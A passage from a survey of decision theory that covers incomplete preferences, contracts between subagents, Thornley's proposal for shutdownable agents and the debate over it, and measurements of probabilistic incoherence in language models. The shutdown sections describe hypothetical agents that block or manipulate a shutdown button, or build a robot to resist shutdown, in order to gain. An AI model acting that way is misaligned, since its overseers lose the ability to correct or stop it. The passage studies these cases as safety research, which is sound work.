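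*A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) uses negative dominance to argue against incompleteness itself, in judgements about what is better. Suppose two lives, a and b, are incomparable, and a+ is slightly better than a. In one lottery, a coin decides which of two people gets life a and which gets b. In the other, both get a+ on heads and both get b on tails. The second lottery gives each person a better prospect, an even chance of a+ or b instead of a or b. It therefore seems better overall, by a Pareto principle for prospects. But if a and b are incomparable, an outcome in which the two people have different lives also seems incomparable to one in which they have the same life. No result of the second lottery is then better than any result of the first, so negative dominance implies that the second lottery is not better. Tarsney and colleagues conclude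 that many such cases of incomparability cannot exist. Their argument involves no exploiter or series of trades, so a rule for avoiding money pumps does not answer it. Someone who accepts such incomparability has to reject negative dominance, the Pareto principle or one of the steps about which outcomes are incomparable.

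## Contracts between subagents that complete their preferences, from 2023

An agent with preferential gaps can avoid paying for what it could have kept, but it may still pass up gains. Alice and Bob passed up a gain when each vetoed one of two trades that together would have left Alice with two more peppers and Bob no worse off. Wentworth concluded from this that a group of agents does not in general act like an agent.

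Soares replied that sensible traders would accept both trades. Alice would then give Bob a pepper, and each would end up one pepper ahead. They could gain even if they couldn't trade with each other. Suppose both know that an outsider will offer one of two deals, with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the amounts are reversed. If each vetoes any loss, they will refuse either deal. If they agree in advance to accept whichever deal is offered, each expects to gain almost $500,000.

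This led Wentworth to retract, in *Why Not Subagents?* (written with David Lorell), his 2019 claim that there need be nothing wrong with incomplete preferences. They argue that members of a veto committee have reason to sign contracts that turn the committee into a utility maximiser, and that a single agent with incomplete preferences has the same reason to bind or change itself. A committee without such a contract follows a dominated plan, although nobody exploits it.

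### A contract about pizza

In the essay's example, John and David have to share one pizza. They give the toppings these utilities.

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

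Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy form such a triple, as do the egg less $1, the egg and the wedding album from the previous section. No utility function fits such a triple, because C would need the same utility as both A and B.

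If transitive preferences contain no such triple, a utility function fits them. The options fall into groups, and the agent has no preference between members of the same group. If the agent prefers one member of a group to an option outside the group, it prefers every member to that option. We can therefore rank the groups and assign each a utility.

John and David could agree that John will stop vetoing swaps from mushroom to anchovy and David will stop vetoing swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. This may be a bad deal for one of them. If pepperoni offers are much more common than anchovy offers, David gives up a lot of anchovy and gets little back. The contract therefore uses a lottery, held as soon as they sign, in which John gives up his veto with probability p and David gives up his with probability q.

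The subagents can choose p and q. The probability that they end up with anchovy rises continuously with p and falls continuously with q.

1. They work out how likely they would be to end up with anchovy if both always gave up their vetoes.
2. If this is more likely than without a contract, they keep q at 1 and lower p. At p = 0 anchovy would be less likely than without a contract, so by the intermediate value theorem some p in between leaves its probability unchanged.
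3. If it is less likely, they keep p at 1 and lower q in the same way.

The contract then leaves the probability of anchovy as it was and moves some probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer.

Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with probability 0.5 each, and receive at most one offer. If they have mushroom, someone offers anchovy with probability 0.2. If they have anchovy, someone offers pepperoni with probability 0.4.

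| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| p = 1, q = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| p = 1, q = 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

If both subagents always give up their vetoes, anchovy becomes less likely, so they lower q. At q = 0.5, the contract moves 0.1 of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, and each subagent gains 0.1.

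Half the time, David keeps his veto after the lottery, and the committee still has no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. But it now prefers both to mushroom, so no strongly incomplete triple is left, and a utility function that gives anchovy and pepperoni the same value describes the committee's preferences. If David loses his veto, the committee ranks all five toppings.

Many other contracts would help both. With p = 1, John gains 0.4q − 0.1 and David gains 0.2 − 0.2q, so both gain at any q between 0.25 and 1. John wants q close to 1, while David wants it close to 0.25. Soares thought agents need some shared idea of fairness to agree on a value, and suggested giving each a utility halfway between their best and worst deals. Here that means q = 0.625, with a gain of 0.15 for John and 0.075 for David.

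Wentworth and Lorell argue that as long as a group's preferences are strongly incomplete, its members can gain from another contract. Unless bargaining breaks down, they keep making contracts until a utility function fits the group's preferences. Wentworth and Lorell do not say which contract the group will choose. They add that an outsider could charge for arranging the contracts, and they ask economists why nobody has got rich this way if markets really have no representative agent.

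### What the members have to foresee and believe

Wentworth and Lorell offer the argument as a sketch and point out several weaknesses. John and David judge each offer as if no other would follow, yet they sign a contract because of its effect on future offers. This combination makes sense if the planning happens outside the two subagents. A designer, evolution or a training process could complete the preferences of a short-sighted system.

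If the members look ahead too, they should value each pizza for what they may get in exchange for it. Suppose there are two occasions, each with a 0.5 probability that a vegetarian offers them sausage for mushroom, and they expect no other offers. Before the first occasion, mushroom is worth 3.5 to John and 3.25 to David, more than pepperoni is worth to either. If neither offer comes, mushroom is worth only 2 to John and 1 to David, and both would rather have pepperoni. News about how many vegetarians are around would also change these values. The contract would therefore have to specify a policy that depends on time and evidence, rather than a fixed ranking of pizzas.

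The members also need similar beliefs about future offers. Suppose David thinks an anchovy offer has a probability of only 0.04. He then expects to gain 0.04p − 0.2q from the contract, so he wants q to be less than a fifth of p. John, who still thinks the probability is 0.2, wants q to be more than a quarter of p. No contract suits both, and this is true whenever David's probability is below 0.05.

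Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might still make the deal possible. For example, if John and David also value money, John could pay David to give up his veto. But bets can shift influence to whichever member predicts better, as with Critch and Russell's robot, and then a single utility function over pizzas may not describe the group.

The contract must also be binding. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John loses 1 by keeping his promise and has nothing more to gain from David. Bob is in the same position once he has seen that the cake is red. Soares expects sufficiently intelligent agents to keep such agreements. A designer could avoid the problem by removing the veto.

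### Whether real groups take sure gains

By the end of their exchange, Soares and Wentworth agreed that avoiding money pumps is easier than taking every sure gain. Wentworth pointed out that systems which control valuable resources face competitive pressure not to let outsiders pump those resources away, but he saw no similar pressure against path-dependent preferences. An argument that both would benefit, he said, will not make the pancreas and the thalamus start trading energy at private prices. Many traders in financial markets also coordinate badly.

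Soares agreed that this describes many existing systems. But he expected that an AI system powerful enough to change the course of history wouldn't pass up free resources, and he thought the pancreas was a poor guide to such a system. Wentworth still thought that studying bacteria and markets would help explain human values, which come from systems that may never have made these contracts.

Wentworth's examples suggest that the contract argument is strongest for subagents that can communicate, enforce agreements and form similar expectations. Subagents inside a trained network may be unable to do any of these things, but training could complete the network's preferences instead if this improved its performance.

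### Preferential gaps and the off switch

Wentworth returned to the argument after more than a year because Thornley had proposed, in a contest entry, using incomplete preferences for AI safety. The proposal concerns the shutdown problem, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

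In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) explains why complete preferences make it hard to build an agent that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory (a possible life that ends in early shutdown) and a long one. Any improvement to the long trajectory makes the agent prefer it and so gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown, while any improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. The agent has neither reason only if it is exactly indifferent, which will rarely be the case.

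Thornley's remedy is to train the agent to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. It then has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths, and no improvement to either, however large, creates one. He adds the condition that an agent with no preference between some outcomes will not give anything up to make one of them more likely.

In his example, an agent cares only about paperclips, and can either allow shutdown or spend a paperclip's worth of resources on resisting it.

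| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, and the agent does not care which case is more likely, so it allows shutdown.

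If agents tend to fill their preferential gaps, they might lose this safeguard. Wentworth and Lorell concluded this and wrote that anyone who wants to use incomplete preferences for safety must find a way around their argument. Thornley answers that an agent can use resolute choice to escape money pumps. That removes one reason to fill the gaps, but the contract argument gives another, which is that the agent may gain by filling them.

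### Trammelling

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replied to the contract argument. He thinks the argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless it prefers the alternative. An agent that uses his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans and can avoid dominated ones without completing its preferences.

In the pizza case, for example, the committee can choose among four lottery-free plans before John and David know which pizza they will start with.

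| Plan | John's gain | David's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only anchovy for mushroom | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Accept only pepperoni for anchovy | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Accept both | +0.3 | 0 |

Accepting both swaps is better for John than refusing both, and no worse for David. Petersen's rule therefore excludes the plan of refusing both. The committee may pick any of the other three plans, since none of these is better than another for one member without being worse for the other member. If the committee sticks to its choice, it does not follow a dominated plan.

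But the committee now accepts at least one swap that it used to veto. This raises the worry, which Petersen calls trammelling, that an agent following his rule might come to act over many choices as if its preferences were complete.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this does not happen for agents that know what choices may lie ahead. They describe a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get the hay, but that does not mean it prefers hay, because it could equally well have walked towards the water. The rule lets an agent choose freely among acceptable plans at the start, and its later actions only carry out that choice.

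This argument does not cover an agent that discovers choices it had never considered. For these cases, Petersen extends the rule so that the agent also avoids anything worse than an option it knowingly passed up. Suppose someone gives up the egg for what they think is simply the album, and then finds that they can swap the album for the egg less $1. They have no preference between the album and the egg less $1, but the extended rule requires them to keep the album because they could have had the egg without losing $1, so trammelling does occur in this case.

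Petersen proves limits on how far trammelling can go. If the agent discovers new choices but no new outcomes, there is no trammelling. If new outcomes appear, we can sort all the outcomes into classes so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can then still choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, because the best outcome in each class always remains acceptable. In the example, one class contains the egg and its soured versions, and the other contains the album and its soured versions. The agent will therefore always be free to choose between the egg and the album, though it may never be free to choose the egg less $1 over the album.

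The sorting works only if comparability is transitive, which it isn't for John and David. Their committee can compare anchovy with sausage and sausage with pepperoni, but not anchovy with pepperoni, so this limit doesn't protect the gaps in their preferences. The limit fits Thornley's proposal much better. If the agent can rank all trajectories of the same length, each length forms its own class, and the best trajectory of each length stays acceptable. The proofs about newly discovered choices leave out chance events, though Petersen expects including them would change little.

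### Wentworth's rejoinder

In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen had only moved the trammelling to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences. Someone who wants to shut the agent down cares about what it actually does. If it picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then prevented its operators from pressing it, the fact that it could equally have picked the opposite plan would hardly help them.

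Petersen answered that his rule alone was never meant to make an agent shutdownable. Thornley needs the gaps so that the agent has no reason to give anything up to change when shutdown happens, and further conditions determine how it chooses. The gap also remains visible in behaviour, because an agent with the gap may pick the album over the egg today and the egg tomorrow, which an agent that preferred the album would not do.

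Wentworth then described the problem in terms of two subagents, one that cares about what happens if someone presses the button and one that cares about what happens if nobody does. They could gain by trading influence across situations. For example, suppose the system will face one of two equally likely situations, and each subagent gets 0 when the button ends up in the state it does not care about.

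| Situation | First subagent's utility if someone presses the button | Second subagent's utility if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 |

If the system leaves the button alone and people press it half the time in either situation, each subagent expects a utility of 1. If the subagents instead agree to press the button in the first situation and block it in the second, each expects 1.5. The overall chance of shutdown is still one half, but the system now manipulates the button every time.

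Another commenter described an agent that holds an option A and can swap it for B, and then swap B for A+, an improved version of A. The agent has a gap between B and each of the other options. Petersen's rule excludes keeping A, because A+ is better, so the agent must swap A for B even though it has no preference between them. Petersen replied that the agent may stop at B or go on to A+, so neither result is mandatory. But both plans require the first swap. If that swap involved pressing a shutdown button, the agent would press it because doing so could lead to A+.

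Wentworth and Petersen did not resolve the dispute. Wentworth's main question was whether a capable agent that follows the rule would still refuse to pay to press or block the button. Petersen saw no sign in his results that it would pay, but he had not yet analysed an agent that met all of Thornley's conditions together.

### How the gaps might close

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley conceded more than Petersen had. He wrote that agents with gaps in their preferences do get trammelled to some extent, and that after a wide enough variety of choices they would behave like agents with complete preferences. He also noted that agents have a reason to protect their preferences, since losing them would make their current goals harder to achieve, but no similar reason to protect their gaps.

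He suggested that the agent's indifference to shutdown times might protect the gaps in its preferences. Filling a gap uses resources, so if filling it brings no benefit no matter when shutdown comes, the agent will prefer to leave it alone.

Thornley later showed that such an agent will have complete preferences over the choices it actually faces. A competent agent never gives any shutdown time probability zero, because no evidence could then raise that probability. So even a choice between allowing and resisting shutdown is a choice between lotteries over the same set of shutdown times. Under some further conditions, the agent ranks these lotteries by adding up its expected utility given each shutdown time, ignoring how likely each time is. In the paperclip example, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2.

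The gaps then appear only in training, when the agent chooses between trajectories that are certain to have different lengths. In use, the agent behaves like someone who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they will die. In the paperclip case, the gaps close without giving the agent a reason to resist shutdown. The safety of the proposal therefore depends more on how the gaps close than on whether they do.

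These agents do not always shut down safely. Thornley gives an example of what earlier researchers called managing the news. A money-making agent will earn $2 and then learn the result of a coin toss. After a bad toss, it will run for one more period and earn nothing. After a good toss, it could earn $3 in that period, but its owners will probably shut it down first. The overall probabilities are 0.5 for late shutdown with $2, 0.4 for early shutdown with $2 and 0.1 for late shutdown with $5. The agent's expected earnings, given late shutdown, are therefore $2.50.

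Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown only if the toss is good. This swaps the 0.4 and the 0.1, which raises the expected amount with late shutdown to $3.33 and leaves the amount with early shutdown at $2, so the agent builds the robot. Much like the two subagents that traded influence over the button, it gains by making late shutdown coincide with good opportunities. This casts doubt on Thornley's earlier suggestion, because an agent can sometimes benefit from committing itself to care about when shutdown happens.

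Thornley expects this to cause few problems in practice. The agent has to commit itself before it hears the news, because resisting would no longer benefit it afterwards, and committing uses resources. But a small cost may not stop the agent from committing. If the robot costs $0.10, the two amounts become $1.90 and $3.23, which add up to $5.13, compared with $4.50 for not building it.

Researchers have begun to train agents to have such gaps in their preferences. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) used a reward that shrinks when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, it cannot alternate between lengths, so it does best by choosing the length at random. Thornley counts such random choice as a lack of preference, whereas Wentworth's committee shows a lack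 of preference by keeping what it has.

*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with deep reinforcement learning. Its agents move around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. They learned to choose short and long games almost equally often and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent can do well on this measure of success and still collect fewer coins than it could. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An agent that chooses evenly between them collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. The loss has no upper limit, because we can keep adding coins to the long game. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that they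 will be better off not paying their taxes whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

Thornley had answered a similar comparison by pointing out that his agent, unlike the tax dodger, has no preference between the outcomes whose probabilities it ignores. This defends the agent's reasoning, but the agent's owner would still prefer the 100 coins.

Thorstad also doubts that this drawback is necessary. A request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the consequences may comply without any gaps in its preferences. This would not help with an agent that cares only about paperclips, the kind Thornley wants to guard against. But if developers share Thorstad's view of the drawback, they have a reason to train the gaps away even if the agent would have kept them.

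## Measured sure losses in language models and their components, from 2024

Thornley and colleagues trained small agents to have preferential gaps. Other researchers have tested how coherent existing language models are by asking them for many probabilities or choices and calculating how much a trader could be sure of gaining from the answers. These gains are hypothetical, since the models answered questions but did not trade, and the figures measure only how inconsistent the answers are.

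### From a verdict to an amount

Under the Dutch book theorem, an agent's prices either are coherent or expose it to a sure loss. This test is too strict for language models, which may give a candidate a 48 per cent chance of winning on one run and 50 per cent on the next. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) therefore measured how large a profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's forecasts.

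They treat a model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, a program that changes its prices as people trade with it. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from p to p′ gains log p′ − log p if the event happens, and log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p) if it does not. Suppose a model gives an event probability 0.5 and its negation 0.6. A trader who moves these prices to about 0.45 and 0.55 gains 0.01 either way, and no other move guarantees more. If the model gives 0.89 and 0.01, the total is also off by 0.10, but the guaranteed gain is about 0.057, because under this rule an error of the same size gives the trader more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

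Paleka and colleagues checked eight language models from 2024 against ten rules of probability. One rule is that the probability of "P and Q" must equal the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. Models with more consistent answers tended to be more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. The correlation was above 0.9 for some rules, but for others consistency was a poor predictor of accuracy.

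The researchers also tried to improve forecasts by making them more consistent. Their program asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent under the rules used to adjust them, but not under other rules, and they were no more accurate.

### The largest guaranteed profit

Each of those rules covers only a few related questions. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead look for the best set of bets on all the questions they put to a model. Let pᵢ be the probability the model states for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. A trader buys bᵢ tickets on event i, with a negative number for tickets sold. The largest profit the trader can guarantee is

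max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The sum is the trader's gain in outcome j, and the minimum is the gain in the worst outcome. The trader chooses the bets that make this minimum as large as possible. Without the limit on the total stake, the trader could multiply any sure profit indefinitely. The problem can be solved exactly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a quantity under linear constraints.

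In their example, a model forecasts a stock's return, measured in standard deviations. It gives probability 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The third probability should equal the sum of the other two, which is 0.7833. The table shows the trader's gains from one ticket on each event.

| Trade | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return |
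|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on −1 to 0 for 0.4000 | +0.6000 | −0.4000 | −0.4000 |
| Buys a ticket on 0 to 1 for 0.3833 | −0.3833 | +0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| Sells a ticket on −1 to 1 for 0.8167 | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | +0.8167 |
| Total | +0.0334 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 |

The trader has staked three units, so the profit per unit is 0.0334/3, or 0.01113. Andrews and Sarkar show that this is also the size of the smallest adjustment that would make the answers coherent, measured by the largest change to any one probability. Raising the two smaller probabilities and lowering the largest, each by 0.01113, is enough here. De Finetti used the same geometry with a different measure of distance.

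A low score does not imply accuracy. A model certain that all share prices would rise by exactly 150 per cent would score zero. The score also depends on which questions the researchers ask, since adding questions can raise it but never lower it.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, 100 stock-days in total. They gave each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days, without the company's name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They divided returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges can form. They put each question in a separate session, as if it came from a different user. Across all versions of the experiment, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

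GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was the most coherent, with an average guaranteed profit against it of 0.002 per unit staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at 0.199. For comparison, an agent with credence 0.75 in both heads and tails scores 0.25. Since the models gave four decimal places, rounding could account for at most 0.00005.

Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Still, the more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Paleka and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by making a model more coherent, but this did not work. The correlation may exist because more capable models do better on both measures.

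The researchers used GPT-OSS-120B to test how the wording and grouping of questions affect coherence.

| Change | Effect on the guaranteed profit |
|---|---|
| Ask about all 14 events in one query | Falls almost to zero |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Falls |
| Show how often past returns fell in each range | Falls |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Rises |
| Tell the model to count past returns, then use judgement | Rises sharply |
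| Name the company and add a recent headline about it | Rises sharply |
| Add an irrelevant note from the user | Usually rises, sometimes about tenfold |

The irrelevant notes included "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. The largest effects came from a note in which the user expressed optimism and another in which the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70 per cent. If a note like the second pulls every answer towards 70 per cent, the answers will be incoherent, because an event and its complement cannot both be that likely.

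Questions with more logical connections also led to more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added joint questions about two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply, the average profit rose by 0.0024. Among sets with the same number of questions, they found higher profits where the questions were more closely linked.

Averaging repeated answers helped only a little, because 95 per cent of the answers were the same on all five runs. In the terms of the Hot Mess study, most of this incoherence is consistent rather than random, so a trader could exploit it without leaving standing offers and waiting for the model's answers to change.

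Because the method does not use outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also apply it to forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The average profits were between 0.007 and 0.008. The researchers stress that nobody can trade at these prices. They studied only one kind of forecast, so the ranking of models might differ for other kinds.

### One model in separate conversations

GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when given all 14 questions together, which suggests that much of the problem comes from asking them separately. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with forecasting questions about political, economic and social events. They built 30 scenarios that could reveal three kinds of violation, such as giving a less demanding event a lower probability than a more demanding one.

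In separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and violation. When the same questions were asked in one chat, the share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These models can evidently apply the rules when the chat includes their earlier answers. Separate chats are like Paul and Mitch when the two cannot talk to each other. If a firm uses answers from separate chats together, whoever set up the system is at fault.

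Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves that even a perfectly trained language model can give different prices for the same claim in different contexts. Suppose half of the training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and writes formally 80 per cent of the time, and the other half comes from an author who denies it and writes formally 20 per cent of the time. A model that predicts this text as well as possible will give the claim probability 0.8 in a formal context and 0.2 in an informal one.

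A trader can ask informally and buy a ticket for 0.20, then ask formally and sell it for 0.80. The trader gains 0.60 whether or not the claim is true, which is 0.30 per unit staked because there are two trades. When the two authors' habits mirror each other, as they do here, the gain on one ticket equals the difference between the shares of their text that each writes formally. More data or a larger model would not prevent the loss, because the model already predicts the text perfectly.

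In the training text, style is evidence about who is writing, and so about what the writer will assert. One could therefore object that the model has done nothing irrational. Dragonevskiy accepts the point about the training text, but replies that people using the model choose the style of their questions freely, and their choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. The puzzle of the hats is similar. Alice's credence was not a safe price because the bookie could choose whom to approach, and here the trader can choose how to ask. The theorem therefore shows a mismatch between predicting text and quoting prices, but not how large the mismatch is in models that developers have trained further.

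Dragonevskiy also measured incoherence in four small models by reading the probabilities they assigned to possible answers. The typical guaranteed profit within a single question format was low enough to meet a preset criterion for abandoning the project. A later analysis compared prices in a Russian yes-or-no format with those in an English true-or-false format.

| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit between formats |
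|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 |

The low figures within a format are partly misleading, because a model can satisfy many rules of probability without sensible credences by giving answers probabilities near 0 or 1. Qwen2.5-7B did this for almost every answer, including answers about fictional places and objects, for which it had no evidence.

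In another experiment, Dragonevskiy trained the smallest Qwen model to reduce a simulated trader's profits. In the first version, the model ended some runs by giving everything a probability of 0.5, and others by giving extreme probabilities that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. Adding a penalty for inaccurate answers to known facts made these failures much rarer. With the penalty, the trader's average profit between formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 after ordinary training on the same facts, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 85 per cent rather than 83. The penalty alone, without the trader, did not reduce the profit between formats. The method was less reliable on the larger Qwen model, which lost its accuracy on facts in one of four runs.

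### Coherent specialists in an incoherent system

A system with several components may send related questions to different models. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) describes a system that forecasts which sector will produce the largest public offering by an American AI start-up in 2026. It sends a yes-or-no question about each of four mutually exclusive outcomes (infrastructure, model developers, applications and everything else) to a different specialist.

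Each specialist is coherent, because any probability between 0 and 1 is a coherent answer to one such question. But the four probabilities add up to 2.50. A bookie could sell the system one ticket on each outcome for a total of 2.50 and pay back only 1. No specialist would detect the inconsistency, because none has the information that the four outcomes exclude one another.

Kotawala gives a condition under which this cannot happen. When each question belongs to one component and the system takes that component's answer, coherent components guarantee a coherent system if and only if every combination of answers that is coherent within each component is also coherent overall. If some combination is coherent within each component but not overall, components that give those answers will each be coherent but will form an incoherent system.

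The condition concerns logical relations between events, not whether one event influences another. If one component gives a probability for rain and another gives one for a home win, any two values are compatible, even if the home team plays badly in the rain. But if a third component gives a probability for "rain and a home win", it must not exceed either of the other two, and must be at least their sum minus 1. The third component cannot ensure this without access to the other two probabilities.

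Kotawala tested how often such failures occur, using questions from Paleka and colleagues and from the prediction market Polymarket. Four small or mid-sized models answered all the questions in each set, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to make them coherent. For each question, the system then used the answer of a randomly chosen model, so any incoherence came from mixing the models. The experiment covered 1,876 combinations.

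| How the questions are related | Share of combinations that were incoherent |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of several outcomes happens | 94% |
| One event is the negation of the other | 66% |
| The third event is "A or B" | 43% |
| The third event is "A and B" | 33% |

Kotawala repeated the first row's test with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The share rose slightly, to 97.8 per cent, but the average distance from the nearest coherent answer fell from 0.118 to 0.072. When four separate runs of a single model replaced the different models, between 22 and 60 per cent of the distance remained, so differences between models are only part of the cause.

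The size of the failure depends on how much the specialists disagree. For exclusive outcomes, the expected squared distance from coherence is the variance between the specialists' answers, averaged over the outcomes. The corresponding formulas came within 7 per cent of the measured values for three of the four kinds of relation. A designer who knows how much the components disagree can therefore estimate the size of the failure before assigning questions to components.

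These results come mostly from random assignment, which is not how a deployed system would choose its specialists. In a smaller test with 20 sets of outcomes, a language model chose the specialists and gave them some context. The average distance was about half that under random assignment, but all 20 sets were still incoherent.

### Repairing the combined answer

The system can repair its answer by moving to the nearest coherent set of probabilities (a projection). If the outcomes are exclusive and one of them must happen, this usually means subtracting the same amount from each probability. For example, if the four specialists gave 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the total would be 2.5, which is 1.5 too high. Subtracting 0.375 from each gives 0.425, 0.325, 0.225 and 0.025.

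This repair reduces the total squared error whichever outcome occurs, here by 4 × 0.375², or about 0.56. The same principle applies when two colleagues with credences of 0.4 and 0.6 both move to 0.5. Only the total is guaranteed to fall, so the error on a single question can increase. That may be one reason why making answers more consistent did not improve the forecasts that Paleka and colleagues tested. The guarantee also holds only if the system has the right list of logical relations. Kotawala found no clear improvement for "A or B" questions and suspected that some recorded outcomes did not fit the stated relation.

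Projection does not identify which specialist made a mistake. In the example, it lowers both the 0.4 and the 0.8 by 0.375, even if the specialist who said 0.4 was well informed. The resulting answer is coherent but may still be confidently wrong.

Averaging also avoids the failure, because if every component answers every question coherently, the average of their answers is coherent too, as with any linear pool. But with four components, this requires four times as many answers, and designers usually divide questions among specialists to avoid producing those extra answers.

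Kotawala also tested whether language models could solve the problem themselves. Giving specialists search results did not help. Telling them about the other outcomes reduced the average distance, but more than half of the sets still had a distance above 0.05. Asking another language model to combine the answers worked better, leaving 15 per cent above that level. A planner with stronger reasoning, which could question the specialists repeatedly, eliminated the incoherence in all 200 trials, using about 6.7 calls per outcome. Projection needs only one call per outcome, but it has an advantage in this comparison because Kotawala supplied the logical relations. In a free-form conversation among agents, someone would first have to work out those relations.

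How much money bettors lose to the incoherence depends on whether they correct the system's probabilities before using them. Kotawala simulated bettors on 1,252 sets of questions, each set with one winning outcome. For a bettor who divided a sum among the events in proportion to the system's stated probabilities, the repair raised the average log payoff by 0.168, equivalent to about 18 per cent more money per bet. For bettors who first made the probabilities coherent themselves, the gain was only 0.006, and the margin of error included zero.

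### What a trader can extract over time

These measurements concern answers to a fixed set of questions, but an agent can also lose money because of how its credences change. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a trader can extract from such an agent in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*. Let D be the largest difference between the agent's present probability for any event concerning what it is predicting and the average probability it expects to give that event after its next update. If the agent must always be able to pay what it might owe, the most a trader can be certain of taking is a fraction D/(1 + D) of the agent's wealth.

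The person in the rover example has credence 0.3 in a landing. They assign probability 0.4 to a launch and plan to have credence 0.5 in a landing if the launch happens, so their expected future credence is 0.2. D is therefore 0.1, and a trader can take at most 0.1/1.1 of the person's wealth for certain, which is about 9 per cent, or 9 cents if the person starts with $1.

1. The person pays $0.27 for a ticket that pays $0.91 if the rover lands.
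2. They sell, for $0.18, a promise to pay $0.91 times whatever their credence in a landing turns out to be after the launch attempt. They now have $0.91.
3. After the launch attempt, they sell a ticket that pays $0.91 if the rover lands. The price is exactly what they owe on the promise.

The two landing tickets cancel out, so the person ends up with $0.91 in every case. A trader cannot raise the stakes further, because after the first two trades the person has just enough to pay the largest amount the promise could require.

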